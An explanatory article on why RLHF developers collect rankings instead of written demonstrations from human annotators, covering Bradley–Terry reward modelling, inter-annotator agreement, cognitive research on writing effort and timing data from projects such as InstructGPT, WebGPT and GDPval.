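# Why human annotators rank AI outputs instead of writing them, and what this does to quality, speed and focus on a principle

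## What annotators are asked to do

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, after which it produces fluent text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models respond when asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the structure of the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later training, gives the president's name and dates in office, then stops.

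Much of that later training has used data from annotators, people whom developers pay or recruit to write or judge answers (papers also call them labelers, raters or contractors). An annotator can write an answer for the model to imitate, score a model's answer, or say which of several model answers is best. Developers have come to rely heavily on comparisons, usually explaining that people find it easier to pick out a good answer than to write one.

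### One prompt, three tasks

Suppose a user types: "I've had a sore throat and a slight fever since yesterday. What should I do?"

In the writing task, the annotator sees only this prompt and a blank box. She writes a demonstration, which is the answer the model should have given. Here, that answer is to rest, drink plenty of fluids, take a painkiller at the dose on the packet, and see a doctor if the fever lasts or swallowing becomes hard.

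In the rating task, she sees the prompt and one answer from the model, which she has to score from 1 to 7. The answer is warm, detailed and mostly fine, with tips on honey and lozenges, but one sentence near the end contains bad medical advice to finish any antibiotics left over from an earlier illness. She might give it a 2 or a 4, depending on what she takes the numbers to mean.

In the ranking task, the same answer appears beside a second one that is shorter, rather dry, and leaves out the antibiotics. She puts the dry answer first, without having to decide whether it deserves a 5 or a 6. Her judgement is a comparison, which is a ranking of two answers. When there are more, she ranks them all from best to worst.

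*AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), describes a typical weakness of each format. Demonstrations work poorly when the task exceeds the demonstrator's expertise. People find it hard to keep scores calibrated and consistent across outputs. Comparisons don't record the size of a difference. An annotator who prefers one answer makes the same click whether she thinks the other is slightly worse or dangerous.

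Real projects mix the tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote demonstrations and judged model outputs. They gave each output a score from 1 to 7 and a set of yes/no labels, such as "gives harmful advice", then ranked all the outputs. They were encouraged to use ties when two outputs seemed about equal. OpenAI tested candidates separately for writing and ranking, with soft cutoffs of 6 out of 7 for demonstrations and 75% agreement with the researchers on comparisons.

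The formats also overlap. Some developers ask for a graded comparison, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though Lambert notes that early projects which collected eight such grades still reduced them to a plain A-or-B before training. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-scored answer with a lower-scored one. They can't turn comparisons into ratings, because a comparison doesn't show whether both answers were excellent or both were terrible. The preferred answer may well be wrong, just less wrong than the other.

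### How training uses the data

Demonstrations are the training data for supervised fine-tuning, which some papers call behavioural cloning. For each written answer, training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Ouyang and colleagues did this with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The demonstrations were mostly short, and half of those written for customers' prompts had 39 tokens or fewer.

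Developers use comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how good people would find the answer. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty if it drifts too far from where supervised fine-tuning left it. At OpenAI, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers instead of annotators. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Both approaches are called preference training.

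Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning trains a model token by token towards one specific text, whereas preference training works on whole responses and includes examples of answers the model should avoid. For example, a demonstration of good advice on sore throats includes a warning about leftover antibiotics only if the annotator thinks to add one.

Lambert reports in the September 2026 edition that, since 2022, text generated by strong models has largely replaced human-written demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preference data, academic work finds that AI judgements perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset. Developers today therefore have the option of using AI for both writing and ranking instead of paying people to do either, which OpenAI did not have in 2022.

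### From a choice to a reward

An annotator says only "this one", and the reward model has to produce a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns every item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the total:

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so one writes each strength as e^r, where r is the reward. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

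P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If the reward model gives the dry answer 2.0 and the friendly one with the antibiotics 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers the dry answer is then 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%.

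Training compares this prediction with the annotator's actual choice. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to that choice. If the annotator picks the dry answer, the loss is 0.20. If she picks the other, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes on the difference in rewards about four and a half times as hard. A surprising choice therefore affects the reward model much more than an expected one, whether it reflects good judgement or a misclick, which is one reason the accuracy of individual comparisons matters.

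The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scale until the human demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also assumes that each answer has a single underlying reward and that disagreement is noise around it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defends the Bradley–Terry model because it yields a simple loss, and does not claim that the model captures every reason why preferences vary.

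Choosing between two options doesn't record how much better one is, and this can change the result. Ji and colleagues relay an example in which option A is always worth 1, while option B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to those choices scores A about 0.4 higher than B. Careful scores would have shown that B wins by a large margin when it does win.

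### How a ranking becomes many comparisons

A ranking of K outputs contains a comparison for every possible pair, which makes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Four outputs give 6 and nine give 36. OpenAI showed its annotators between four and nine outputs at a time, expressly to speed up collecting comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues report that rankings for 33,000 prompts yielded about ten times as many pairs.

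These pairs are not independent evidence. Once an annotator has ranked four answers A, B, C, D, the three neighbouring pairs determine the other three, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Six independent choices would have 64 possible outcomes, but four answers without ties can be ordered in only 24 ways. Misreading one answer out of nine can also make up to eight of the 36 comparisons wrong.

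Because of this dependence, when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass through it made the reward model overfit: it fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which trained reward models on researchers' judgements of hypotheses, instead dropped pairs that followed from others. With those pairs included, accuracy was near 90% on the training data and below 60% on test data, where random guessing would get 50%. A figure for "comparisons per hour" therefore overstates the speed of ranking if it counts every derived pair as a separate human judgement.

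### Agreement, chance and kappa

Most prompts have no answer key, so researchers often judge annotation by the agreement rate, which is how often two annotators give the same judgement on the same item. At OpenAI, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group hired without the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

Such figures mean little without chance agreement, the rate at which two people would coincide if their judgements had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for it:

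kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Take two annotators who each compare the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Second prefers A | Second prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| First prefers A | 45 | 15 |
| First prefers B | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 75 pairs. The first annotator chose A 60% of the time and the second 55%, so by chance both would choose A on 33% of pairs (0.60 × 0.55) and both B on 18% (0.40 × 0.45). Chance agreement is 51%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.49.

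The correction for chance agreement lowers the score most when one label is rare, as labels for harmful content usually are. Suppose two annotators check 100 answers for harmful advice and each flags six, but they have only two flagged answers in common. They agree on 92 of the 100 answers, but they would be expected to agree on about 89 by chance, so kappa is only 0.29.

Correcting for chance agreement also makes studies with different formats comparable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had people choose the best of four text samples. Its authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 72.6% in OpenAI's later study. If chance agreement is what uniform guessing would produce, it is 25% with four options and 50% with two, and the corrected values are nearly identical, at 0.47 and 0.45. The 2019 authors agreed with their hired annotators only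 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other, or roughly 0.17 and 0.28 after correction. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, since two annotators can agree perfectly when both like the friendly tone and both miss the problem with the antibiotics.

### Easier than what?

The case for ranking combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. One is that annotators get through more items in an hour by ranking than by writing. Researchers can test this by timing annotators, but the results are harder to compare because a demonstration supplies a whole answer, while a comparison supplies only one yes or no.

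Another claim is that ranking gives more accurate data about the quality of outputs. Testing this requires a standard outside the annotators, such as questions with known answers or expert judgement. Without one, researchers can measure how much the annotators agree with one another.

Both claims also depend on what ranking is compared with. Lambert compares it with writing, calling it "far easier" to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares it with rating, and notes that a person may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two is better. People often summarize both comparisons as "ranking is easier", but evidence for one doesn't support the other. Ranking could take a tenth of the time of writing and still be no more reliable than a 1–7 score. The debate over ranking and rating is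 also much older than language models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a dataset with both kinds of judgement, cites survey research from 1985 that found the two similar for measuring overall preference, and a study from 2000 in which forced ranking separated people's preferences more sharply.

The remaining claim is that a developer can focus ranking on one principle, a stated standard such as honesty or harmlessness, by changing the question. An annotator asked which reply to the sore throat is more helpful might reasonably choose the friendly, detailed one. If she is asked which is less likely to cause harm, she should choose the other, and neither choice is an error. OpenAI made this kind of change, asking annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The evaluation guidelines named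 medical advice as a high-stakes domain in which extra helpfulness could not excuse even a slight loss of truthfulness or harmlessness. A developer who changes priorities can show annotators the same pair again with a new question, but needs a new text to replace a demonstration that breaks the new rule.

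## Why choosing should take less effort than writing

Papers on preference training tend to assert, without elaborating, that choosing is easier than writing. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what developers try to align models with, makes this claim and adds that comparing improves efficiency and accuracy. It cites projects that collected comparisons, but no measurement of which task annotators found easier.

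The claim that choosing takes less effort than writing rests on three arguments. Writing takes more mental work than judging, people judge differences better than absolute levels, and people can recognise good answers they couldn't have written.

### The work in each task

To write a reply about the sore throat, the annotator has to understand the prompt, decide what a good answer contains, recall the medical facts, organize and phrase them, and check the result for mistakes. To rank two replies, she has to understand the prompt, read both replies, find where they differ, and decide which differences matter. Ranking still requires some idea of what a good answer contains, but she doesn't have to come up with the facts or the sentences herself.

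In 1980, John Hayes and Linda Flower proposed an influential model that divides writing into planning ideas, translating them into sentences, and reviewing the result. Writers switch among these constantly. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes later removed planning and reviewing as separate processes and added working memory, the small store where people hold information while using it. He called its absence from the original model an obvious oversight.

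Kellogg (1987), in *Effects of topic knowledge on the allocation of processing time*, measured how much attention each process takes. Thirty students wrote an essay on why the United Nations should stay in New York. About every 30 seconds a computer beeped and the student had to say "Stop" as fast as possible, then press a button to show whether he or she had been planning, translating or reviewing. The more attention the writing took, the slower the reaction. Sixty more students did the same with other topics. Reaction times were roughly twice as long during writing as at rest, and the average delays, in milliseconds, were:

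| | Planning | Translating | Reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 366 | 317 | 359 |
| Second experiment | 295 | 289 | 290 |

Drawing on earlier studies, Kellogg judged that writing takes about as much effort as playing chess and much more than reading. Translating ideas into sentences took up about half of the writing time from start to finish.

Ranking saves a lot of work by removing the translating and much of the planning. Annotators still have to read and evaluate, which are parts of reviewing, and reviewing took as much effort as planning in both experiments. Kellogg's data are therefore good evidence that ranking is a smaller job, but weaker evidence that a minute of careful ranking is less tiring than a minute of writing. The comparison is loose, because Kellogg's students reviewed and corrected their own essays, while annotators who rank don't have to correct anything.

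The order of difficulty isn't settled either. Levy and Ransdell summarise Kellogg's work as showing that planning takes the most effort, reviewing less and producing text the least, but in the second 1987 experiment the three didn't differ significantly. The kind of text also matters. Kellogg's later study, *Competition for Working Memory among Writing Processes*, found that all three processes left writers with equal spare capacity when they wrote stories, which need little planning.

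Writing took less effort when students knew the topic. In the first 1987 experiment, Kellogg grouped students by their scores on a quiz about the United Nations. In the second, he randomly assigned students to write about either university tuition, which they had presumably thought about, or a fictitious club whose members give away everything they earn over $50,000. In both experiments, the students with more knowledge put in less effort but wrote about as fast and as well as the others. A nurse should therefore need less effort than a layperson to write the sore-throat demonstration.

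Knowledge seems to have the opposite effect on reading. Kellogg cites experiments by Britton and Tessor in which people who knew more about a subject put more effort into reading about it, perhaps because they had more knowledge to use. If both findings carry over to annotation, the gap in effort between writing and ranking shrinks as annotators know more about the topic.

Developers can also make writing easier. *Attentional Overload And Writing Performance* reports that judges rated documents higher when the writers had first prepared a written outline, but that starting with a rough draft brought no benefit. An annotator who has a list of points to cover has an easier task than one who starts with nothing, so the advantage of ranking depends partly on how much help the writers get.

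### Recognition and recall

Writing depends on recall, whereas ranking often needs only recognition. In a standard memory experiment, people who have studied a list of words can usually pick out more of them from a longer list than they can write down unaided, because seeing the words prompts their memory. Similarly, an annotator who would never have thought to warn against taking leftover antibiotics may still see the mistake in a sentence that recommends it.

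The cue does have to appear in at least one reply, though. If neither mentions that trouble breathing calls for urgent care, the annotator has to remember it herself. If only one does, the contrast shows her what the other left out, which is an advantage of comparing replies over scoring them one at a time.

Recognition also gets harder as the wrong options become more plausible. Experimenters can make a memory test much harder by adding words that resemble the studied ones, and two answers from the same language model are often very similar.

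### Judging differences

The argument for comparing over scoring starts from the fact that a score requires a standard, and people's standards vary. Take two annotators who score the same four answers from 1 to 7:

| Answer | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

The second annotator scores every answer one point lower, so the two disagree on every score but agree on which answer is better in all six pairs. The difference in strictness causes errors if the developer saves money by sending each answer to only one annotator. If the strict annotator scores B and the lenient one scores C, both answers get a 4, although both annotators think B is better. If the strict annotator were two points stricter instead of one, C would score higher than B.

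A simple remedy is to subtract each annotator's average from her scores. The averages here are 4.5 and 3.5, and both columns become 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5. This works only if the annotators saw answers of similar quality and each kept to her own standard, which people often fail to do. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, a 2021 study by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons of the ways people teach machines, cites earlier research in which people gave overly positive rewards and their ratings shifted over time.

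Comparing answers removes only the disagreement that arises because some annotators score more generously than others. If one annotator cares most about warmth and another about safety, they will still rank the answers differently.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone put comparison on a mathematical footing in 1927 with his law of comparative judgement. He supposed that the same item strikes a judge differently from one occasion to the next, and that these impressions scatter around an average in a bell curve. The judge prefers A whenever her impression of A, on that occasion, is higher than her impression of B. From the share of judgements that favour A, one can then work out how far apart the two averages are:

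S_A − S_B = z_AB × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

S_A and S_B are the average values of the two items, σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the impressions, and r is the correlation between them. z_AB is the share of judgements favouring A, converted into a distance on the standard bell curve. If judges prefer A 82% of the time, z_AB is about 0.92. With standard deviations of 1 and no correlation, the square root is 1.41, so A is about 1.3 units above B. The Bradley–Terry model works in much the same way but uses a logistic curve instead of the bell curve.

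For annotation the interesting term is r. An annotator who is tired and irritable at the end of the day may think less of everything she reads. If she judges two answers together, her mood lowers both impressions and largely cancels out. In the formula that is a positive correlation, which shrinks the noise in the difference. Suppose A really is better by 1 unit and both standard deviations are 1:

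| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 72% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 99% |

When different people score the two answers, or one person scores them weeks apart, r should be near zero, so comparing the answers side by side could greatly improve accuracy. It could also reduce accuracy, because a brilliant answer can make the one next to it look worse than it is, which can turn r negative, as in the first row.

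The law doesn't determine which of these happens, because it is a method for building a scale from choices and takes r as given. It is also no reason to prefer rankings over scores as such. The benefit comes from judging the answers together, so an annotator who scores two answers one after the other, with both in view, gets the same cancellation when someone subtracts one score from the other.

The other classic source is George Miller's 1956 paper "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two". Miller reviewed experiments in which people had to identify one stimulus at a time, such as which of several tones they had just heard. They almost never confused two or three tones but often made mistakes with five or more, and even their best performance amounted to telling about six pitches apart. The limit was about four levels for saltiness and ten or more positions for a point on a line. Yet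 people can detect much smaller differences in pitch when they hear one tone directly after another, so the difficulty lies in matching a single stimulus to a remembered standard.

For annotation, this is an argument against fine scales, such as marks out of 100. It is a much weaker argument against the 1–7 scale that OpenAI's contractors used, which has about as many steps as Miller's limit allows. The analogy is also imperfect because Miller's tones varied only in pitch. He found that people could identify many more stimuli when the stimuli varied in several ways at once, as answers to a prompt always do.

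### Recognising answers one could not write

Many people can spot a clumsy translation without being able to write a graceful one. AI safety researchers often state the general claim as "evaluation is easier than generation". For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand means trying up to 24 primes one after another, while checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Computer scientists study the same gap in the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most expect the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

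When comparing answers, an annotator can reward one that is better than any she could have written, so her writing ability doesn't limit the quality of the data as it does with demonstrations. This argument is more about quality than effort, since the advantage would be worth having even if ranking were exhausting.

The factoring example works so well because the annotator can check the answer by multiplying the factors. If one output were only "8,633 is prime" and the other only "8,633 is not prime", she would have to do the division herself or guess. If she did the division, ranking would save her only the typing. Many ordinary prompts are like this to some degree, such as questions about whether a contract is enforceable or whether a piece of code has a security hole.

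Developers can reply that the model should show its working, which helps when the annotator can check each step separately. But the annotator must check every step before accepting an argument, even though one bad step is enough to reject it. A long, fluent argument with a single flaw near the end could easily take more time to check than a short correct one takes to write.

Writers can also stay within what they know, while judges may have to assess claims they would have avoided making. An annotator who is unsure about painkillers can write "follow the dose on the packet". But if she has to judge an answer that recommends 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol every four hours, she needs to know or look up the usual adult limit of four grams a day, and work out that this dose taken round the clock adds up to six.

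Defenders of ranking have two better arguments. The first is that an annotator often needs to understand only part of an answer to reject it. She can rank the answer that suggests leftover antibiotics last without knowing the correct dose of any drug. The second is that some comparisons can be wrong, because a reward model learns from thousands of them and random mistakes tend to cancel out.

Mistakes that annotators share don't cancel out. If most annotators favour confident prose when they can't check the content, the reward model will learn to favour it too, and more comparisons of the same kind will reinforce that preference. The reward model's quality therefore depends heavily on whether annotators' errors on difficult outputs are random or biased in the same direction. We can't infer which from the fact that checking is easier than solving in arithmetic.

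### Two texts at once

Ranking also takes effort that writing doesn't. A writer only has to read the prompt before starting, while an annotator who ranks has to read several answers and keep them all in mind. Two 500-word answers add up to 1,000 words of reading, and nine add up to 4,500. The annotator may also have to compare a point in the third sentence of one answer with something in the last paragraph of another.

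Koppol and colleagues tried to estimate the effort each way of giving feedback takes by counting how much material the person has to look at and how many different responses are possible. Someone who ranks N outputs looks at all N and chooses among N! possible orders, which is 2 for a pair and 362,880 for nine outputs. Someone who gives a demonstration looks at no model output, but the number of possible responses is enormous because it multiplies with every action or word. The researchers expected mental load to rise with the number of possible responses.

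When the researchers tested people, demonstrations were among the easiest formats, although by that way of counting they should be far harder than comparisons. The researchers suggest that people take shortcuts, since nobody captioning a picture considers every word they know. The number of things an annotator could write is therefore a poor guide to how hard writing is, and the number of possible rankings is presumably a poor guide to how hard ranking is. An annotator ranking nine answers can set aside the two worst and never consider most of the 362,880 possible orders.

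The annotator can also reread the answers, which stay on the screen, so she doesn't have to remember everything. But rereading takes time, and the longer the answers, the more it reduces the time she saves by choosing instead of writing.

### What researchers have measured

Very few experiments have directly measured how mental load differs between types of feedback. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) remarked in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* that researchers had proposed and evaluated many types but had seldom discussed how they compare. Neither of the two studies described here used long written answers, so they are indirect evidence about language models.

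Koppol and colleagues analysed data from 144 of the people they recruited online. Half worked on a game in which a spacecraft has to land upright between two flags, and half on one-word captions for photographs. Everyone gave four kinds of feedback, answering five questions for each. They demonstrated the task by flying the lander or typing a caption, gave a single attempt a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two attempts, and marked the best stretch of a flight or the region of a photo that best justified a caption.

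To measure mental load, the researchers had participants press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, much like Kellogg's beeps, and also asked them to rate their mental effort on a nine-point scale. Marking part of the material felt hardest in both tasks. The results for comparisons against demonstrations were as follows:

| | Lander game | One-word captions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated mental effort | No significant difference | No significant difference |
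| Reaction to the circle | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time per item | Comparing took longer | No significant difference |
| Confidence in the response | Lower when comparing | Lower when comparing |
| Order of preference among the four | Demonstrating first, comparing second | Comparing second, demonstrating third |

The researchers concluded that the data did not support the common idea that comparing is more user-friendly than demonstrating because it needs fewer inputs. Lander participants also rated choosing between two flights as harder than giving one flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This fits poorly with the view that relative judgements come more naturally, although a two-point scale is much simpler than one from 1 to 7.

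The two measures of load also disagreed. In the caption task, people rated marking a region as the hardest format by far, yet they reacted to the circle fastest while doing it. The researchers attribute this to harder tasks taking longer, which gave people more chances to attend to the circle. Neither measure reflects effort alone, and a study that used only reaction times could have concluded that marking a region was the easiest format.

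These findings may apply only partly to language models. Flying a simple lander is fun and typing one word takes a moment, but an annotator who has to explain a legal doctrine in four paragraphs must do a lot of planning and phrasing that these participants didn't. Still, the study undermines any general rule that choosing is easier than producing. When the demonstration is short, as many of OpenAI's were, watching or reading two alternatives can take as much effort as making one.

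In a more recent robotics study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee by choosing between pairs of simulated movements. The study compared their reported workload with that of 12 others, from an earlier study, who had taught a robot by moving its arm by hand. Both groups filled in NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, effort and similar items. Physical demand was much lower for choosing, at 3.8 against 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, which was not a significant difference. Without the physical item, the scores were nearly level, at 20.1 for choosing and 22.7 for moving the arm.

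With groups this small, the near-tie is weak evidence that the mental load is equal. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval for that last gap from about 9 points in favour of demonstrating to about 15 in favour of comparing, so either method could have a substantial advantage. The clear saving was in physical work, but annotators who type do little physical work anyway.

The same study has firmer evidence that telling people what to focus on makes questions easier to answer. In some rounds, the robot named the one feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance between the mug and the person, and asked participants to focus on it. All 12 people answered questions with and without these explanations. Naming the feature significantly lowered the workload they reported and made the questions easier to answer, and the robot learned their task more accurately.

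However, participants didn't clearly prefer the explanations. One was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the others, and another liked balancing the features without direction. In the study's simulations, learning from questions about a single feature was quick at first but got worse as they continued, because the answers carried no information about how to trade that feature off against the rest.

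## How much faster ranking is in timed annotation work

Several projects have logged how long annotators took, but few timed writing and ranking on the same material. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), in which one pool of trained annotators did both tasks.

### The same annotators doing both tasks

The project trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels. Because the model could take in only a few pages at a time, software cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book.

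Annotators worked on one step at a time. For a demonstration, they read a passage and wrote a summary of up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). For a comparison, they read the passage and chose between two summaries written by the model. Both tasks used the same guidelines on coverage, accuracy and coherence. OpenAI paid by the hour, so annotators didn't earn more by rushing.

For these passages, Wu and colleagues estimated 2.5 minutes to read the text, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two. Including reading time, a demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took 4, so an annotator could finish about nine demonstrations or 15 comparisons in an hour.

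Choosing itself took well under half as long as writing, but the overall advantage is smaller because the annotator had to read the passage either way. The longer the source, the smaller the share of total time that choosing saves. When annotators read entire books for the final evaluation, reading took over 12 hours on average and writing the summary took a little over one more. Even if choosing between two summaries took no time, a comparison would still take 12 of those 13 hours.

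### Sharing the reading

OpenAI saved much more time by having annotators read a passage once and then make several comparisons. They typically saw three summaries and compared every pair, which gave three comparisons. Dividing the 2.5 minutes of reading among them gives about 0.8 minutes per comparison, and adding 1.5 minutes for the choice brings the total to 2.3. The measured time was even lower, at 1.8 minutes. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because each summary appears in two of the three pairs, so the annotator has less new material to take in, and because the three answers partly determine one another.

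This is the basis for their statement that comparisons were over three times as fast as demonstrations. That is correct per label, but the annotator saved little time per passage. She spent about 5.4 minutes comparing three summaries, which produced three labels, and 6.5 minutes writing one summary. At the higher levels of the book, where the texts were longer, a set of three comparisons took 10 to 15 minutes, the same as a demonstration.

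Writers could in principle also spread their reading time over several summaries of the same passage. If they wrote three per passage, each demonstration would take 4.8 minutes, and comparisons would be only about twice as fast. OpenAI tried this briefly but stopped because one person's summaries of the same passage were too similar to be worth collecting.

How much a developer can save this way depends on how much of the reading the comparisons share. A 600-token passage with 128-token summaries is close to ideal, because most of the text is common to every comparison. The question about a sore throat is the opposite case, because nearly all the reading is in the replies and there is no long source text that the annotator can read once and use for several comparisons.

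### What the hours bought

Fast labels are useful only if models learn from them. OpenAI's earlier work on summaries had found that preference training worked better than imitation, but the imitated summaries came from Reddit users and were often poor. Wu and colleagues wanted a fairer test, in which the same careful annotators supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons.

They used a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and the short passages from the beginning of each book. Three models had supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. The researchers then took the two smaller-data models and gave each preference training on about as many comparisons as it had seen demonstrations. At 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 per comparison, the four datasets that matter here cost the following:

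| Training data | Annotator time | Quality of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations + 5,000 comparisons | about 690 hours | About equal to 10,000 demonstrations |
| 10,000 demonstrations | about 1,080 hours | |
| 10,000 demonstrations + 10,000 comparisons | about 1,380 hours | Clearly better than 20,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 demonstrations | about 2,170 hours | |

After the first 5,000 demonstrations, adding 5,000 comparisons improved the model as much as adding 5,000 more demonstrations, so the advantage of comparisons was that they took less time. After 10,000 demonstrations, imitation had begun to show diminishing returns. Adding 10,000 comparisons at that point took 300 hours and improved the model more than adding 10,000 demonstrations, which took almost 1,100 hours.

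Annotators made these comparisons in sets of three, so 10,000 comparisons came from only about 3,300 rankings. Comparisons derived from the same ranking overlap, but the result already reflects any information lost that way.

It is still one experiment, on a small model and a single kind of task. Both mixed datasets began with thousands of demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that comparisons could have replaced them. The hours also leave out the engineering that preference training requires. The size of the gap depends on how well the researchers tuned the imitation model, though Wu and colleagues did test several settings for it and had annotators judge the results. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), another OpenAI project, found that careful tuning of the imitation model closed much of the initial gap between it and a model with preference training.

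### When the answers need checking

Annotators for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-based web browser, took on average about 15 minutes to produce a demonstration and about 10 to make a comparison. The questions came mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For a demonstration, an annotator searched the web, collected quotations and wrote an answer of about a paragraph that cited them. For a comparison, she judged two of the model's answers, each with its own references.

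Choosing was so slow because each comparison involved many steps. The annotator read the question and the first answer, rated how trustworthy its sources were, and marked each claim for relevance and for how well the references supported it. She then did the same for the second answer, compared the two on unsupported claims, usefulness and coherence, and gave an overall preference, which was the only judgement used in training.

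Asking only for a simple choice would probably not have cut the time to a minute or two. For most of the project, annotators had to complete every step on only 10% of the items, and on the rest everything except the overall preference was optional. Much of the time probably went on reading the answers and their sources, which a shorter form would not have reduced.

The references also made the comparisons easier. Nakano and colleagues told annotators not to research the facts independently, because that would have been difficult and subjective. Annotators only had to decide whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim. If they had needed to find the sources themselves, they would have been doing much of the demonstrator's job for two answers instead of one.

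OpenAI collected about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons for WebGPT. At the average time for each task, that is about 1,550 hours of demonstrating and 3,590 hours of comparing. Each comparison took less time than a demonstration, but comparisons took more than twice as much of the annotators' time in total because OpenAI collected about 3.5 times as many.

The best WebGPT system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one its reward model scored highest. Annotators preferred these answers to those written by demonstrators 56% of the time, and to single answers from the imitation model 68% of the time. The results don't show whether another hour of annotation would have been more useful for writing demonstrations or for comparing answers. Doubling the demonstrations raised the score of the model's answers by about 0.13, enough to win about 53% of comparisons with the old model,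 while doubling the comparisons made the reward model about 1.8 percentage points more accurate. There is no simple way to convert one of these measures of improvement into the other.

### Longer tasks and newer timings

Judging should have a larger advantage when the work takes a professional most of a day, since there is more work to skip. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from real professional work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. For its 220 public tasks, experts reported needing 404 minutes on average to do the work. Experts in the same occupation took 109 minutes to assess a result the first time they graded a given task. Using median wages, the researchers estimated that doing the work cost $361 and grading it cost $86.

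The two times were measured differently. The 404 minutes are the experts' own estimates, which other experts checked, whereas software logged the 109 minutes. The comparisons were also meant to evaluate models, not to train them. Still, ranking was not quick, at over an hour for each comparison, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

| Task | Producing the work | One comparison or review | Ratio |
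|---|---|---|---|
| Short book passages, one comparison per reading | 6.5 min | 4 min | 1.6 |
| Short book passages, three comparisons per reading | 6.5 min | 1.8 min | 3.6 |
| Web answers with references (WebGPT) | 15 min | 10 min | 1.5 |
| Professional tasks (GDPval) | 404 min | 109 min | 3.7 |

Judging was less than ten times as fast as writing in all of these cases. When annotators spent little time on a judgement, the text they would otherwise have written was also short.

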